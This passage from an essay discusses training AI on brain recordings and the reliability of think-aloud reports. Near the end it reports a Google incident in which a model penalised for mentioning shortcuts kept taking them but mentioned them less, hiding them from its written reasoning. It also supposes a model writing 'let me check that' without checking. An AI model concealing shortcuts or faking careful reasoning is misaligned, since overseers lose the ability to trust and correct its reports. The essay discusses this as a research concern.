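They also brain-tuned the models in the usual way. The tuned models did better than the comparison models in every setting and better than the original models in most, though the originals did better in some. The comparison with the originals matters more in practice, because nobody would deploy a model that had been through the reverse procedure.

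Other researchers have used brain data to train different skills. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) lists a 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues in which brain scans helped improve a model's deductive reasoning, and several studies in which recordings from animals made vision models more robust. However, deductive reasoning is not cognitive dark matter, and developers already improve it with reinforcement learning. A convincing test would use brain data to train a function such as task monitoring and compare the results with those of the best alternative that costs the same.

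### Donoso's proposal

Maël Donoso of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies separately proposed training AI on brain data in January 2026, two months before Mineault and colleagues published their own proposal. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) writes A(t) for a person's actions over time, B(t) for their brain activity and B\*(t) for the available recording of it. All voluntary actions originate in the brain, so a perfect recording would in principle be enough to reconstruct everything the person wrote or said. Donoso is more interested in the information in B\*(t) that is missing from A(t).

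Both proposals would keep current AI methods and add brain recordings to ordinary data. Donoso groups AI's weaknesses differently, under perception, valuation, execution and integration. Execution includes planning and reasoning. Valuation, which Mineault and colleagues do not list, concerns how well a model reflects human values. Since recordings are scarce, Donoso would save them for the most valuable steps in training. Donoso's "reinforcement learning from human brain" would build on a method that now relies on people's ratings, and "chain of thought from human brain" would build on one that relies on examples of written reasoning.

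Donoso also suggests that old recordings will become more useful as neuroscientists learn to find new signals in them. This may be true of some recordings, but better analysis cannot find a person's doubts about a plan in a recording made while they were looking at photographs and not planning anything. The survey of existing datasets suggests that old recordings will often lack the mental activity researchers want to study.

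The information in B\*(t) but not in A(t) also includes a lot of noise, and a scanner blurs the useful part. In one of Merlin and Toneva's datasets, people read a new word every half-second while the scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image spans four words. The blood flow it measures takes even longer to respond, about ten seconds or more, so a brief doubt about one word could easily be lost in the recording.

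If brain-tuning improves a model, developers can use it without knowing what the recorded brain signal means. Someone still has to decide which tasks and brain regions to record, though. And without interpreting the signal, researchers could not conclude from the improvement alone that the model had acquired metacognition or any other specific ability.

### Whether people can report their own thinking

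Think-aloud reports may miss the causes of behaviour, although they seem to avoid this difficulty because people put their thoughts into words themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often do not know why they do things. In one of their studies, passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

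K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that whether people's reports can be trusted depends on what researchers ask for. The people in the shop had to explain a choice afterwards, which encourages guessing. Someone who says what is already in their mind while working on a problem does not have to explain anything. Ericsson and Simon held that such reports are usually trustworthy, though talking may slow the person down.

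Developers who collect records of thought should ask people to say what they are thinking during the task, rather than to justify their choices afterwards. Even then, people can report only what they are aware of. Thinking aloud therefore records planning, or noticing that an approach is not working, much better than it records how someone recognises a face. It may also record abductive reasoning poorly, if the crucial idea arrives suddenly and the person does not know where it came from.

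Training on people's accurate reports of how they think might also make a model better at giving human explanations without making it think any more like a human. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding by carrying the 1, as people do, but it used a different method.

### Google's accidental penalty

A training accident at Google shows how a written record can stop reflecting the process behind it. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

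Developers who trained a model on think-aloud reports would be giving it examples to learn from, not punishing it for what it wrote. But if they scored its reasoning on how closely it resembled a careful person's, the same problem could arise, and the model might learn to write "let me check that" without checking anything.

Mathematics is safer because developers can often reward a step for being correct instead of for sounding careful. Mineault and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training improves mathematical reasoning, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the correct steps for most tasks. Developers could still use human reports as examples, then test the model on something the training did not reward. A long task with a planted mistake would also work as a test here, because the model has to fix the mistake, whatever it writes in its reasoning.

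Brain-tuning needs similar checks. It trains a model to predict brain activity, and the model could in principle do this using a part of its internal activity that it doesn't use to answer questions. Better predictions of the scans would then make no difference to what else the model can do.
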